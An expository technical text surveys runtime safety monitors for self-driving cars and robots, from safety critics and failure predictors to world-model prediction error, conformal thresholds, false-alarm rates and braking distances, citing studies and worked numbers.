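Sometimes a sensor detects a danger but the world model discards that information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines this problem with an obstacle that appears only in the camera image. The filters worked with groups of similar latent states. Almost every safe movement fell into a group that also contained a hazardous one when the latent state was designed for planning, compared with fewer than half when a separate latent state was used for safety. When each filter missed the same share of hazards, the one with the separate latent state blocked about half as many safe actions, without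 any additional sensor.

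## Objectives that depend on outcomes known only later

A sensor can detect ice that is already on the road, but no sensor can measure how the drive will end. An objective that counts later outcomes therefore has a part that the running system can't compute yet. For the return of a whole episode, the division after step t is

G₁ = (r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹·rₜ) + γᵗ·Gₜ₊₁

The part in brackets is the running score Sₜ with discounting. Gₜ₊₁ contains only rewards that the car hasn't received yet. For example, with a discount factor of 0.98 and 1 point per step, a very long drive has a return of 50. The car has collected about 9 of those points after 10 steps and about 32 after 50 steps.

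A safeguard has to protect the rewards that are still unknown, because braking now can change only later rewards. The rewards already collected are useful to the safeguard only as evidence about later ones.

### The 2019 exchange in numbers

The two participants in the 2019 exchange disagreed about how good that evidence is. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each normal step and loses 100 for a collision, with no discount. If it drives perfectly until it hits somebody at step 50, it has 49 points just before the collision, the same as a car on a perfect drive, and −51 just after. No threshold on the running score could have predicted the collision, so the objection that the check comes too late is right about this car.

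A second car keeps its lane poorly and earns only 0.5 points a step, so at step 10 it has 5 points instead of the normal 10. If the monitor makes its first check then and raises an alarm below 75% of the normal score, or 7.5 points, the alarm goes off. If the poor lane keeping leads to a crash at step 50, the warning comes 40 steps early, and the commenter is right about this car.

The commenter's running total takes longer to detect a fault that begins later. Suppose a third car drives perfectly for 40 steps, earning 1 point each, and then earns only 0.5 per step. After n more steps it has 40 + 0.5n points, and the threshold is 0.75 × (40 + n). The score falls below the threshold only when n exceeds 40, because the points from the early steps offset the later losses. A monitor that adds up only the last ten steps would raise the alarm after six bad ones, when the total is 7 and the threshold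 is 7.5.

The running score gives a warning only if the system loses points before the harm occurs. For some sudden failures, engineers can make the score drop earlier by adding a term such as a penalty when the time to collision is short.

### Labels made from the outcome

Some training methods go further and use the outcome to decide what the goal was. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object to a goal position. The reward was −1 at every step until the object was close enough to the goal, and 0 from then on. An untrained arm almost never gets the object there, so nearly every reward is −1 and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Their method gives each attempt a second label:

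1. The arm tries to push a box to a goal g, and the software stores every state, action and reward.
2. The box ends up somewhere else, at g′.
3. The software copies the stored steps, replaces g with g′, and recalculates the rewards as if g′ had been the goal all along.
4. The algorithm trains on both versions.

If a robot arm should have pushed a box 30 centimetres but pushed it only 20, the failed attempt can be relabelled as a success at pushing it 20. The policy receives the goal as an input, so it learns from the relabelled attempt how to push a box 20 centimetres. The relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the arm does but not how the box responds.

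Andrychowicz and colleagues tested three tasks: pushing a box, lifting one to a point in the air, and hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach. The same learning algorithm failed at all three without relabelling and solved them almost perfectly with it. The best version replaced the goal at each step with positions that the object reached later in the same episode. *GCHR* (2025) writes the set of possible new goals for step t as

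{φ(sₜ′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T}

where φ extracts the relevant part of a state, such as the box's position, and T is the last step. Apart from the current position, everything in this set comes from states that don't exist when the arm chooses its action.

The relabelled score would not be useful to a monitor even after the episode ended, because it treats wherever the box ended up as the goal. A box that landed on the floor would count as a success. The score helps to train the policy because it connects actions with their results, but it doesn't measure whether anybody wanted those results.

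The robot can compute the reward for the original goal during the episode if it can locate the box, so this reward is a better candidate. When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved the lifting policy to a real arm, a separate network estimated the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with about a centimetre of noise in its observations. An error of that size would have little effect on the reward, because their simulated tests counted anything within 7 centimetres as a success. In the sliding task, the reward would arrive too late to be useful, because the arm can't correct the puck's path after hitting it.

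A reward based on the remaining distance would suit a monitor better, since it changes at every step. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several such rewards, and none trained a successful policy for any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, apparently because moving it the wrong way lowered the reward. The commenter's step-by-step objectives can therefore make training harder, although engineers could still train on the simple reward and monitor the distance.

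### Forecasts that the car can check within seconds

An outcome's usefulness to a safeguard depends largely on how soon it is known. A car can check a two-second forecast of a cyclist's position after two seconds, but whether a drive succeeded is known only when it ends. A change in the rate of rare crashes shows up only over thousands of drives by a fleet, too late to prevent those crashes.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a monitor for outcomes at the short end of this range. A prediction network in the car generates many possible movements for each nearby road user. The planner calculates what each would cost the car, using a weighted sum of terms such as time to collision, distance to others and comfort. The monitor reuses these numbers:

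1. For each moment in the forecast, it stores the M predicted costs.
2. When that moment arrives, it calculates the actual cost from the positions the car now senses.
3. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as all but n of the predicted ones.

This ignores forecasting errors that do no harm. If a neighbouring car unexpectedly turns into the planned path, the cost rises and the monitor can raise an alarm. If the car unexpectedly turns away, the cost falls, even though the forecast was just as wrong.

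Engineers can choose M and n without any test data. Suppose they call a cost abnormal if it falls in the worst 5% of the predicted distribution, draw 59 samples, and set n to 0. A false alarm is then possible only if all 59 samples miss the worst 5%, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. The paper also gives a limit on the rate of missed abnormal costs, but the two limits always add up to 1, so the second would be about 0.95 here, which is almost no guarantee.

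In practice both error rates were low. The tests used 260 driving scenarios with 2,568 forecast periods, of which Farid and colleagues had marked 3.5% by hand as containing harmful errors. These are the results at each method's best threshold:

| Alarm based on | False alarms | Harmful errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost against predicted costs | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision alone | 17.3% | 13.7% |
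| How improbable the movement was | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The monitor's check took less than 0.1 milliseconds. Over all thresholds, the monitor ranked a harmful period above a harmless one 94.6% of the time, but these thresholds came from the same data as the results. With settings chosen in advance to keep missed errors below 5%, it missed 13.9%, mainly because some errors that people had judged harmful were milder than the worst 5%.

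Because time to collision shortens before a collision, this monitor can catch some of the sudden failures that a running total misses. But it depends on what the car has detected, and it checks the forecast, not the plan. If the network correctly predicts that a cyclist will swerve and the planner drives on anyway, the actual cost matches the predicted cost and the monitor raises no alarm.

### Predicting harm with a safety critic

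For more distant outcomes, engineers can train a network on recorded episodes to predict how each one ended. The label requires hindsight, but the prediction doesn't. Suppose the car that crashed at step 50 was on a drive of 100 steps. After step 40 it has a perfect 40 points. If a good predictor then gives a 0.4 chance of a collision at step 50, the expected score for the rest of the drive is

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (9 − 100) = −0.4

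A normal drive would have an expected score of nearly 60 at that point. The prediction falls ten steps before the crash, while the running total is still perfect.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, predict only the harm and leave out the other rewards. Their safety critic estimates

Q_risk(sₜ, aₜ) = E[cₜ + γ_risk·cₜ₊₁ + γ_risk²·cₜ₊₂ + …]

where c is 1 if a state violates a constraint, for example because the robot has hit an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at its first violation, so at most one term in the sum is 1. If γ_risk were 1, the value would simply be the probability of a violation.

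The critic learns from stored steps by comparing its output with a target:

cₜ + (1 − cₜ)·γ_risk·Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the robot carries it out if Q_risk is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise, a recovery policy trained to minimize Q_risk chooses the action. The critic and the recovery policy form a safety filter. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps this switching rule but finishes training the critic before training the recovery policy.

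The discount limits how early the switch can happen. In one task, a simulated arm had to pull out a red block without toppling the blocks around it, and one version of the system used a γ_risk of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25. A violation that is certain to happen in four steps has a value of 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, which is above the threshold. At five steps the value is 0.24, so the task policy keeps control. If the violation is only 50% likely, the switch happens at most two steps ahead. A larger γ_risk would allow earlier switches, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too large a value spreads the predicted risk over so many states that safe and dangerous ones become hard to distinguish.

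The critic also needs examples of the harm. For the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues provided 20,000 recorded steps, including 363 with a violation, which they produced by adding noise to the arm's movements near the blocks. The system still did well with 1,000 recorded steps, but did much worse when it was not trained on recorded data. Toppling blocks does little damage, but a car company would have to get most of its collisions from a simulator.

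Their measure of performance was the number of successes divided by the number of violations while the robot was learning. By this measure the method did 2 to 20 times better than the next best one in simulation, and 3 times better on a real surgical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. These results show that the critic and the recovery policy work well together. For a monitor, it is also important to know whether the critic had given a warning before the violations that still occurred. The table gives the share of violations in which the recovery policy was already active, with a range where there were two versions of that policy:

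| Task | Recovery policy already active |
|---|---|
| Pulling out a block | 95–98% |
| Maze, known position | 83–86% |
| Maze, camera images | 58–72% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving arm | 27–55% |
| Real arm avoiding obstacles, camera images | 0% |

In the first task, nearly all the violations came after a warning, but the recovery policy failed to prevent them, sometimes perhaps because the warning came too late. On the real arm, every violation came without a warning. The percentages leave out violations that the system prevented, so they don't measure how often the critic detects danger. But they suggest that its warnings are less reliable when it works from images or when something else is moving.

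Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could call a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to train, though a few steps' warning may leave the supervisor little time. On the real arm, the violation labels were estimates from a separate network, which used the robot's readings and joint positions to detect collisions. The critic could not learn to predict collisions that this network consistently missed.

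### Predicting whether a robot will complete its task

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. These models attempt too many tasks for engineers to write a separate check for each. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure predictor that needs only one label per training episode, success or failure. The predictor is a small network that computes a failure score at each step from the model's internal features. During training, every step of a failed episode counts as failing, even those before anything went wrong.

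Training on final outcomes can teach a network to estimate the chance of failure. Suppose 30% of the runs that pass through a certain situation later fail. One version of the network uses a cross-entropy loss, which is lowest on average in that situation when the output is 0.3, the chance of eventual failure given the record so far. The other version adds up a number between 0 and 1 for each step and uses an absolute loss, which favours the more common outcome, so ideally it would add 0 there. Its score is not a probability, and engineers have to use data to set the threshold for a score that is too high.

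As in FAIL-Detect, the threshold comes from successful runs and changes during the task. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that at most a share α of new successful runs should ever exceed it. This guarantee depends on the new runs coming from the same conditions, and it limits only false alarms, so a predictor that always output 0 would satisfy it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) gives a similar guarantee and acknowledges that limiting missed failures would require data from failed runs.

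In simulation, the two versions in *SAFE* gave a failed run a higher peak score than a successful one 77% and 78% of the time on tasks that were not in their training data. The best alternative, which compared the model's features with those from stored runs, did so 74% of the time. Scores based on the model's own output probabilities averaged between 54% and 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

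A peak score may come too late to help, so the paper also compared the alarms with the moments when people judged that a run had failed. In simulation, the alarms could come early in a run, potentially before the failure. In two failed runs on a real arm that the paper illustrates, the alarm came only after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper.

A single label per episode also hides the timing of a failure. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels individual steps in 500 runs from each of three models, and some of those runs went wrong for a while and then succeeded. An episode label counts every step of such a run as a success. A monitor trained on step labels might stop the robot during the bad stretch, even though the robot would have recovered. Which label is better depends on whether the bad stretch was dangerous or only clumsy.

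The predictions get worse in new surroundings. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested the SAFE method on robots that faced clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. They then reran the policies under altered conditions, such as scenes with extra objects, and used these runs both to train the predictor and to set its thresholds. With one model on a real arm, the F1 score, averaged over nine alarm settings, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. With another, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81. However, more than half of these test runs failed, so a detector that called every run a failure would have scored 0.73 with the first model, higher than the improved predictor, and 0.77 with the second. F1 is therefore a poor measure of a detector's usefulness when failures are common.

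To address the same problem, *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses the opening image and the instruction to estimate what kind of unfamiliar condition the robot faces. It then adds that estimate to its failure predictor's inputs.

A predictor that identified the type of failure could also help to choose the fallback, since a dropped cup and a jammed gripper call for different responses. But identifying the type is harder than predicting failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), one version of the method identified the type correctly 54% of the time on a real robot doing familiar tasks, but only 22% of the time on new tasks, where guessing would give 20%. The method also needs many examples of failure, with between 92 and 120 failed episodes in each calibration set.

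Engineers can train the policy itself on outcomes instead of adding a separate predictor. *CalVLA* (2026) trains a model so that its confidence in its own actions reflects whether the task succeeds. After training, this confidence separated failures from successes better than several methods that left the model unchanged, but not clearly better than a simple linear predictor that reads the model's features. The model also completed fewer tasks on average after the training, which is a serious drawback because the linear predictor might have supplied the same warning.

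*π∗0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses outcomes to improve the policy instead. It trains a value function alongside the policy to predict how well an episode will go, and uses it to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better things went after the action than the value function had predicted. The policy receives a simplified version of the advantage as an extra input that marks each recorded action as good or not. In training, this input is a label from hindsight, like a relabelled goal. At run time, engineers can set it to "good" to request good actions.

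Engineers can't use the advantage to check an action before the robot takes it, because the advantage depends on what happens next. They could use the value function if its only inputs are what the robot has sensed so far. But its predictions apply to the policy whose episodes it learned from, so engineers would have to update it whenever they changed the policy.

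## Objectives that need only what the system senses

A value function can run on a robot, but the outcome that would confirm its prediction arrives only later. Other objectives take all their inputs from the system's own sensors and commands, so the running system can compute them with the same formula as the training code. They include costs on the system's motion, self-supervised losses, and the prediction error of a world model. These scores still become available at different times:

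| Score | Inputs | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|
| Motor effort | The command | Before the action |
| Rotation loss: the software turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and a network guesses which | One image | When the image arrives |
| Inverse-dynamics loss: a network infers an action from the observations before and after it | Two observations and the action | One step later |
| Next-step prediction error | The predicted and actual next observation | One step later |
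| 16-step prediction error | 16 predicted and actual observations | 16 steps later |

At 50 steps a second, 16 steps take 0.32 seconds. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second travels 9.6 metres in that time.

### Effort and jerk

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and the comfort terms in driving objectives often penalise it. Software can compute it from four successive positions x, recorded Δt apart:

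jₜ = (xₜ − 3xₜ₋₁ + 3xₜ₋₂ − xₜ₋₃) / Δt³

This formula uses only positions the car measures itself, but it greatly magnifies measurement errors. If each position has an independent error of 1 millimetre and the car records 100 positions a second, the typical error in the jerk is √20 × 0.001/0.01³, or about 4,500 metres per second cubed. That would hide the jerk of an ordinary drive. Engineers can smooth the positions first, which adds a delay, or use an accelerometer, which leaves only one difference to calculate.

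Smoothness may have little to do with success, even when it is measured perfectly. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, recorded a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre, where the main failure was dropping the cable. An alarm based on how smoothly the robot moved caught 25% of the failed runs, while one based on random numbers caught 26%.

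### Policy Adaptation during Deployment

Self-supervised losses can do more than measure behaviour. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, used one to keep training a policy after the reward had become unavailable. They point out that a detailed reward is fairly easy to write for training but often impractical to provide during deployment. In training, their software minimizes

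J + α·L

where J is the reinforcement-learning objective, written so that lower is better, and α sets the weight of the self-supervised loss L. For most tasks, L is the inverse-dynamics loss:

L = (aₜ − g(f(oₜ), f(oₜ₊₁)))²

Here f is a feature extractor that summarises each camera image o, and g is a small network that infers the action a from two successive summaries. A separate control network uses the same features to choose actions. At run time, the software drops J and repeats these steps:

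1. The policy chooses an action and the robot carries it out.
2. The next image arrives, and the software computes L.
3. The software adjusts f and g slightly to reduce L, and leaves the control network alone.
4. The policy chooses its next action using the updated features.

If a patterned tablecloth disrupts the features f produces, they may no longer show how the arm moved, and g infers the wrong action. Correcting f so that its features show the movement again can also restore the features that the control network needs.

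Hansen and colleagues chose to infer the action because predicting the next features has a trivial solution. If f gives every image the same features, the prediction is always right and the loss is zero. A monitor that measures prediction error in learned features has the same weakness if those features can still change.

The updates improved results in 31 of 36 test environments, compared with the same network without updates. These were 19 of 22 simulated control environments with new colours, backgrounds or objects, all four altered mazes, and 8 of 10 robot-arm settings. In randomly recoloured scenes, a simulated two-legged walker's average return rose from 406 to 468. The updates did not help with balancing a pole on a cart over episodes ten times the usual length, where the return went from 7,746 to 7,670, well within the variation between training runs. Images matter less in that task,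 since a policy that received only its own previous actions earned about two thirds of the normal return.

Six of the robot-arm settings used a real Kinova Gen3 arm with policies trained only in simulation. When the arm had to push a cube across a patterned cloth, which also increased friction, its success rate rose from 64% to 88% over 25 trials with the updates. Under flashing coloured lights, it rose from 72% to 84%. The arm already had a perfect success rate when reaching for a target on a plain table, so the updates could not improve it.

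The walker results also give a rough estimate of how much the missing reward would have helped. When Hansen and colleagues retrained the policy with rewards from the recoloured scenes, its return was 395 after one episode of data, 489 after ten and 561 after a hundred. The self-supervised updates reached 468 without any rewards or data collected in advance.

But reducing L can also ruin a policy. In one test, an agent had to collect objects in a maze. After the ceiling's texture changed, updates on the rotation loss raised the return from 128 to 281, while updates on the inverse-dynamics loss lowered it from 166 to −508. Even in the original maze, the inverse-dynamics updates, each a step towards a lower L, took the return from 585 to −416, not far above the −868 of an agent that moved at random. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the features L encourages must be closely enough related to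 the task, and they leave the automatic choice of a suitable loss to future work.

Adaptation can also stop a monitor that uses the same loss, L, from raising an alarm, because the updates lower L whether or not the robot is doing its task any better. A monitor therefore needs a fixed standard. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Check-VLA, which compares a robot's chosen actions with a separately trained world model whose parameters stay frozen.

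### Prediction error as an alarm

Engineers often discard a world model once it has helped to train a policy. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running. At each step the world model predicts the next n = 16 observations, and after those steps have passed the software computes

eₜ = (1/n) · Σᵢ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|

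where x̂ is the predicted observation, x is the measured one, and i runs from 1 to n. When Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by 50% in a simulation, a walking figure kept falling over, and the error rose at each fall.

Another test shows why the size of the error is hard to interpret. The error was about 0.4 while a simulated arm held a ball, and rose to about 1.0 when Domberg and Schildbach tripled the elbow joint's gear ratio. But earlier in the same run, the error had peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball normally. A fixed threshold low enough to detect the faulty elbow would have stopped the arm before it lifted the ball.

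Domberg and Schildbach also hit a real quadcopter in flight with a broomstick. The prediction error jumped, then returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter had regained its balance on its own. They warn that prediction error is not a direct measure of safety. They suggest weighting it with knowledge of the task, for example by giving a car's sideways errors more weight than errors along the road, which are easier to correct.

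### Predictable crashes and harmless surprises

A low error means that the world model can predict what is happening, even if the car is about to crash or already has. Suppose the driving policy ignores a parked lorry 60 metres ahead and continues at 15 metres per second. The lorry looks slightly larger in each new image, as a good world model predicts, so the next-step error stays low for four seconds and rises only at the impact. It then falls again, because the wrecked car is stationary and its next image is very easy to predict.

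The opposite mismatch occurs when the walking robot first steps onto a thick carpet. Its feet sink further than the world model predicts, so the prediction error rises, but the robot may still walk well.

Both mismatches appear in one of Ward and colleagues' recordings. They used the world model's uncertainty, the average spread of its predictions, which is available before the next observation arrives. The uncertainty rose during three harmless aborted grabs, because grabs were rare in the training data. It rose quickly again before the robot dropped a cable, giving the warning a safeguard needs. Once the dropped cable was out of view, the uncertainty returned to normal, although the task had failed.

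For the parked lorry, the prediction itself would be more useful than its error. A world model that looks four seconds ahead could predict the collision, but the monitor would also need some way to recognise the predicted scene as bad, like the classifier that judged whether wax was too hot. The world model must also predict different outcomes for good and bad actions. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) calls a model "failure-insensitive" when its predictions don't separate actions that succeed from actions that fail from the same starting point. One of its measures is the average gap in predicted value:

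Δ = average of [V(x, a⁺) − V(x, a⁻)]

Here x is the starting situation, a⁺ is a sequence of actions that succeeded, and a⁻ is one that failed. If a model gives braking a value of 0.80 and driving into the lorry 0.78, the gap is only 0.02. The model's prediction error may be large after the impact, but so small a gap gives little warning beforehand.

### How well these scores track failure

On short tasks, Ward and colleagues set thresholds meant to pass about 85% of normal runs. Prediction error caught 87.5% of failed runs and the world model's uncertainty caught 95.1%, while both passed about 88% of normal runs. But the test set contained only seven normal and nine failed runs, so each failed run accounts for 11 percentage points of the detection rate, more than the difference between the two methods. A technician was steering the robot remotely, so the experiment did not test a learned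 policy. Ward and colleagues add that harmless changes, such as a different background colour, may cause false alarms.

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) combined a measure of unfamiliarity with labelled examples of known failures. Its system, Gauge, separated successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases with over 90% accuracy on videos of gauge inspections.

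Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, tested a version of Gauge that learned only from successful runs, so it had no examples of failure. They compared it with their own detector, which reads a world model's predictions and learns from whether each training run succeeded or failed. The percentages show how often a failed run had a higher peak score than a successful one:

| Benchmark | Average steps per run | Successes only | Successes and failures |
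|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 88% | 89% |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 80% | 84% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 61% | 76% |

Zhang and colleagues used the best of Gauge's seven scoring methods for each benchmark, so Gauge's figures may be optimistic. The longest tasks also require a robot to move around a house, so the benchmarks differ in more than length. But length alone can make a peak score perform worse. If a harmless surprise happens once in 5,000 steps on average, about 5% of 253-step runs contain at least one, compared with 82% of 8,557-step runs.

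Long tasks also make it harder to judge a single image. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an object resting on a table, which is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after the robot has tried to lift it, and correct after the robot has put it down.

A world model can contain information about failure that its prediction error doesn't reveal. *FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) froze a world model and trained a small network to predict failure from its internal state, using the outcomes of 210 runs. On the seven tasks in its training data, the network scored a failed run above a successful one 84% of the time. On three new tasks, it did so 65% of the time. A score that needs no labels, and measures how well a robot's successive action plans agree, did slightly better on those tasks, at 67%. On runs from a different real robot, a version of the network trained earlier was right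 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. Retraining on labelled runs from that robot raised this to 76%.

The evidence from driving is less encouraging. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a plan counts as a failure if it is more than 2 metres from the expert's path on average over three seconds, or if it adds a collision that the expert's path avoids. The unfamiliarity of the camera images, or of the driving model's internal map, was almost useless for predicting these failures. A monitor trained on labelled failures predicted them well. (Some of these "failures" may have been safe disagreements with the expert.)

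Tests can also overstate how well such scores work. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) examines a score that marks driving clips as novel when a world model predicts them badly. If engineers train the model on one dataset and test it on others, the score can do well just by detecting which dataset a clip came from. For example, it could mark an ordinary stretch of road as novel just because the clip came from a different camera.

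Engineers can reduce false alarms from harmless surprises by requiring a second sign of trouble. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's possible actions are also unusually varied. It predicted 91% of failures and raised far fewer false alarms than a rule that needed only one of these signs. The paper recommends the one-sign rule, which is more sensitive, where a failure could endanger people. Neither rule would raise an alarm if the driving policy's possible actions all led towards the parked lorry on a familiar road.

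Prediction error is better suited to finding faulty sensor data, where the abnormal input is itself the problem. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses a world model's surprise to reject corrupted inputs in CARLA, so the policy can keep driving on the remaining reliable data.

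## Turning a score into a decision to stop

A score can prevent an accident only if software uses it to decide when to stop. The software needs a threshold, enough warning time, and a fallback that is safe to start from whatever state the system is in when the alarm goes off. This applies to both exact scores and run-time estimates.

### False alarms per hour

Suppose engineers set the alarm to go off at scores in the lowest 0.1% of those seen in training, and the car checks its score 10 times a second. That makes 36,000 checks an hour, so if conditions match training, the alarm goes off about 36 times in an hour of normal driving. If a slightly different camera pushed 1% of normal steps below the threshold, the alarm would go off about 360 times an hour.

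Nearly all of these alarms are false. If the car meets a real danger once in 1,000 hours, there are about 36,000 false alarms for each true alarm. If an emergency stop in a live traffic lane also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, a car that stopped at every alarm would cause about 36 crashes for each one it prevented.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures, even when the score ranks cases well. Suppose that a failing run has a worse score than a normal one 95% of the time, and that the scores of both kinds of run follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that only 0.1% of normal runs cross would catch just 22% of the failing ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that tests of *PrefixGuard*, a monitor for language-model agents, showed that good ranking does not guarantee useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

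Averaging the score over time can help. Suppose the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal driving, steps are independent, and a fault lowers the mean to −2. With an alarm threshold of −3.09, 0.1% of normal steps trigger an alarm, but only 14% of faulty steps do. At ten steps per second, there is a 23% chance of no alarm in the first second of a fault. The average of the last ten steps varies less, so a threshold of −0.98 gives the same 0.1% rate in normal driving. The average typically crosses that threshold about half a second after the fault begins, and an alarm is almost certain by the end of the first second.

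But averaging can hide a brief failure. A single step at −8 among nine normal ones gives an average of about −0.8, which raises no alarm. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) propose combining three checks. The first looks at the present moment, the second looks at the recent past and can detect oscillations, and the third extrapolates trends into the near future. They had tested only the first.

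Averaging also helps less when successive scores are similar, as they usually are in video. If the scores were independent, requiring two low scores in a row would reduce the 36 false alarms an hour to about one every 28 hours. But if low scores come in bursts of ten, the same rule would still raise a false alarm for almost every burst.

### Calibrating the threshold on whole runs

Conformal prediction, which set the threshold for the *SAFE* failure predictor, avoids the problem of similar successive steps by counting runs instead. Robot monitors often use it with a failure score, for which higher is worse. In its simplest form, it works like this:

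1. Record n successful runs that played no part in training.
2. Find the highest failure score in each run.
3. Sort these n values, and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm if the score in a new run exceeds the threshold.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th-lowest value. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the runs' highest scores are ranked. The chance that it lands in the top five and raises a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives this limit on the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run of up to a fixed maximum length.

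A very low false-alarm rate α requires many successful calibration runs, because the ranked list of n calibration scores must include position (n + 1)(1 − α). To limit false alarms to one in 10,000 drives, a company needs at least 9,999 successful calibration drives. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for a finite number of runs, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

A single threshold for the whole run also fails in cases like Domberg and Schildbach's simulated arm, whose prediction error was higher during a normal pickup than during a later elbow fault. Zhang and colleagues use a threshold that changes with time:

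δₜ = μₜ + q·σₜ

Here μₜ is the average score at step t in successful runs, and σₜ measures how much the score normally varies at that step. To find q, the software calculates the largest value of (score − μₜ)/σₜ in each calibration run and takes the (1 − α) quantile of these values. Suppose q is 3 and σₜ is always 0.1. If the average error is 1.4 during the pickup and 0.4 afterwards, the threshold is 1.7 during the pickup and 0.7 afterwards. An elbow fault with an error of 1.0 would trigger the alarm after the pickup. This method works when runs follow similar schedules. An average for step 500 of a drive is of little use, because the car might be at a junction in one run and on an empty motorway in another.

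All these guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and deployment runs would not change their joint probability. Ward and colleagues list changes that break this assumption, including hardware wear, sensor drift, and new surroundings. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out that engineers have no calibration runs for tasks the robot has never attempted. Engineers can refit the threshold as conditions change, but if a camera lens clouds over slowly, monthly refitting could make the fault look normal.

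### A simple threshold against more complex monitors

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested how much a more elaborate decision rule adds. Their monitor reads a safety signal sₜ as a language model writes, and raises an alarm the first time sₜ falls below a fixed threshold λ. They choose the highest λ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

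where R(λ) is the share of n safe calibration outputs that would trigger an alarm, and ε is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. With 99 safe outputs and an ε of 0.10, at most nine of them may trigger an alarm.

This limits the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold with a higher rate. A second version replaces R(λ) with a cautious upper estimate, which keeps the rate below ε for all but a small share of calibration sets. This version generally needs more data and detects fewer failures.

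Schirmer and colleagues gave the same signal to both versions and to e-valuators, which learn how the signal behaves at each step and add up the evidence in a sequential statistical test. In one test, two language models solved mathematics problems and a separate network rated each step. The fixed thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, much earlier than the e-valuators. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions in some settings, though one version of the e-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit at strict settings with the weaker model. An e-valuator also caught the most failures in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, but the fixed thresholds caught the most on another dataset of harmful text.

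The delay figures include only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor can appear faster if it misses failures that show signs late. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector for robots can similarly have a short detection time if it raises very few alarms, or raises one immediately in every run.

The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate network's ratings with the weaker model's own word probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught at a false-alarm rate of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%. This is good evidence for trying a simple threshold first and working on a better signal. But the experiments covered only language models, which can stop halfway through an answer without danger, unlike a car at speed, which needs time and space to stop.

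### Warning time

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop and covers v²/(2b) metres. If the alarm comes τ seconds after the first sign of danger, the car covers another v·τ metres before it starts to brake. At 15 metres per second with braking of 6 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 seconds and 18.75 metres, and a delay of half a second adds 7.5 metres:

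| Speed | Braking | Time to stop | Braking distance | Distance with 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 2.5 s | 18.75 m | 26.25 m |
| 30 m/s | 6 m/s² | 5 s | 75 m | 90 m |
| 15 m/s, on ice | 1 m/s² | 15 s | 112.5 m | 120 m |

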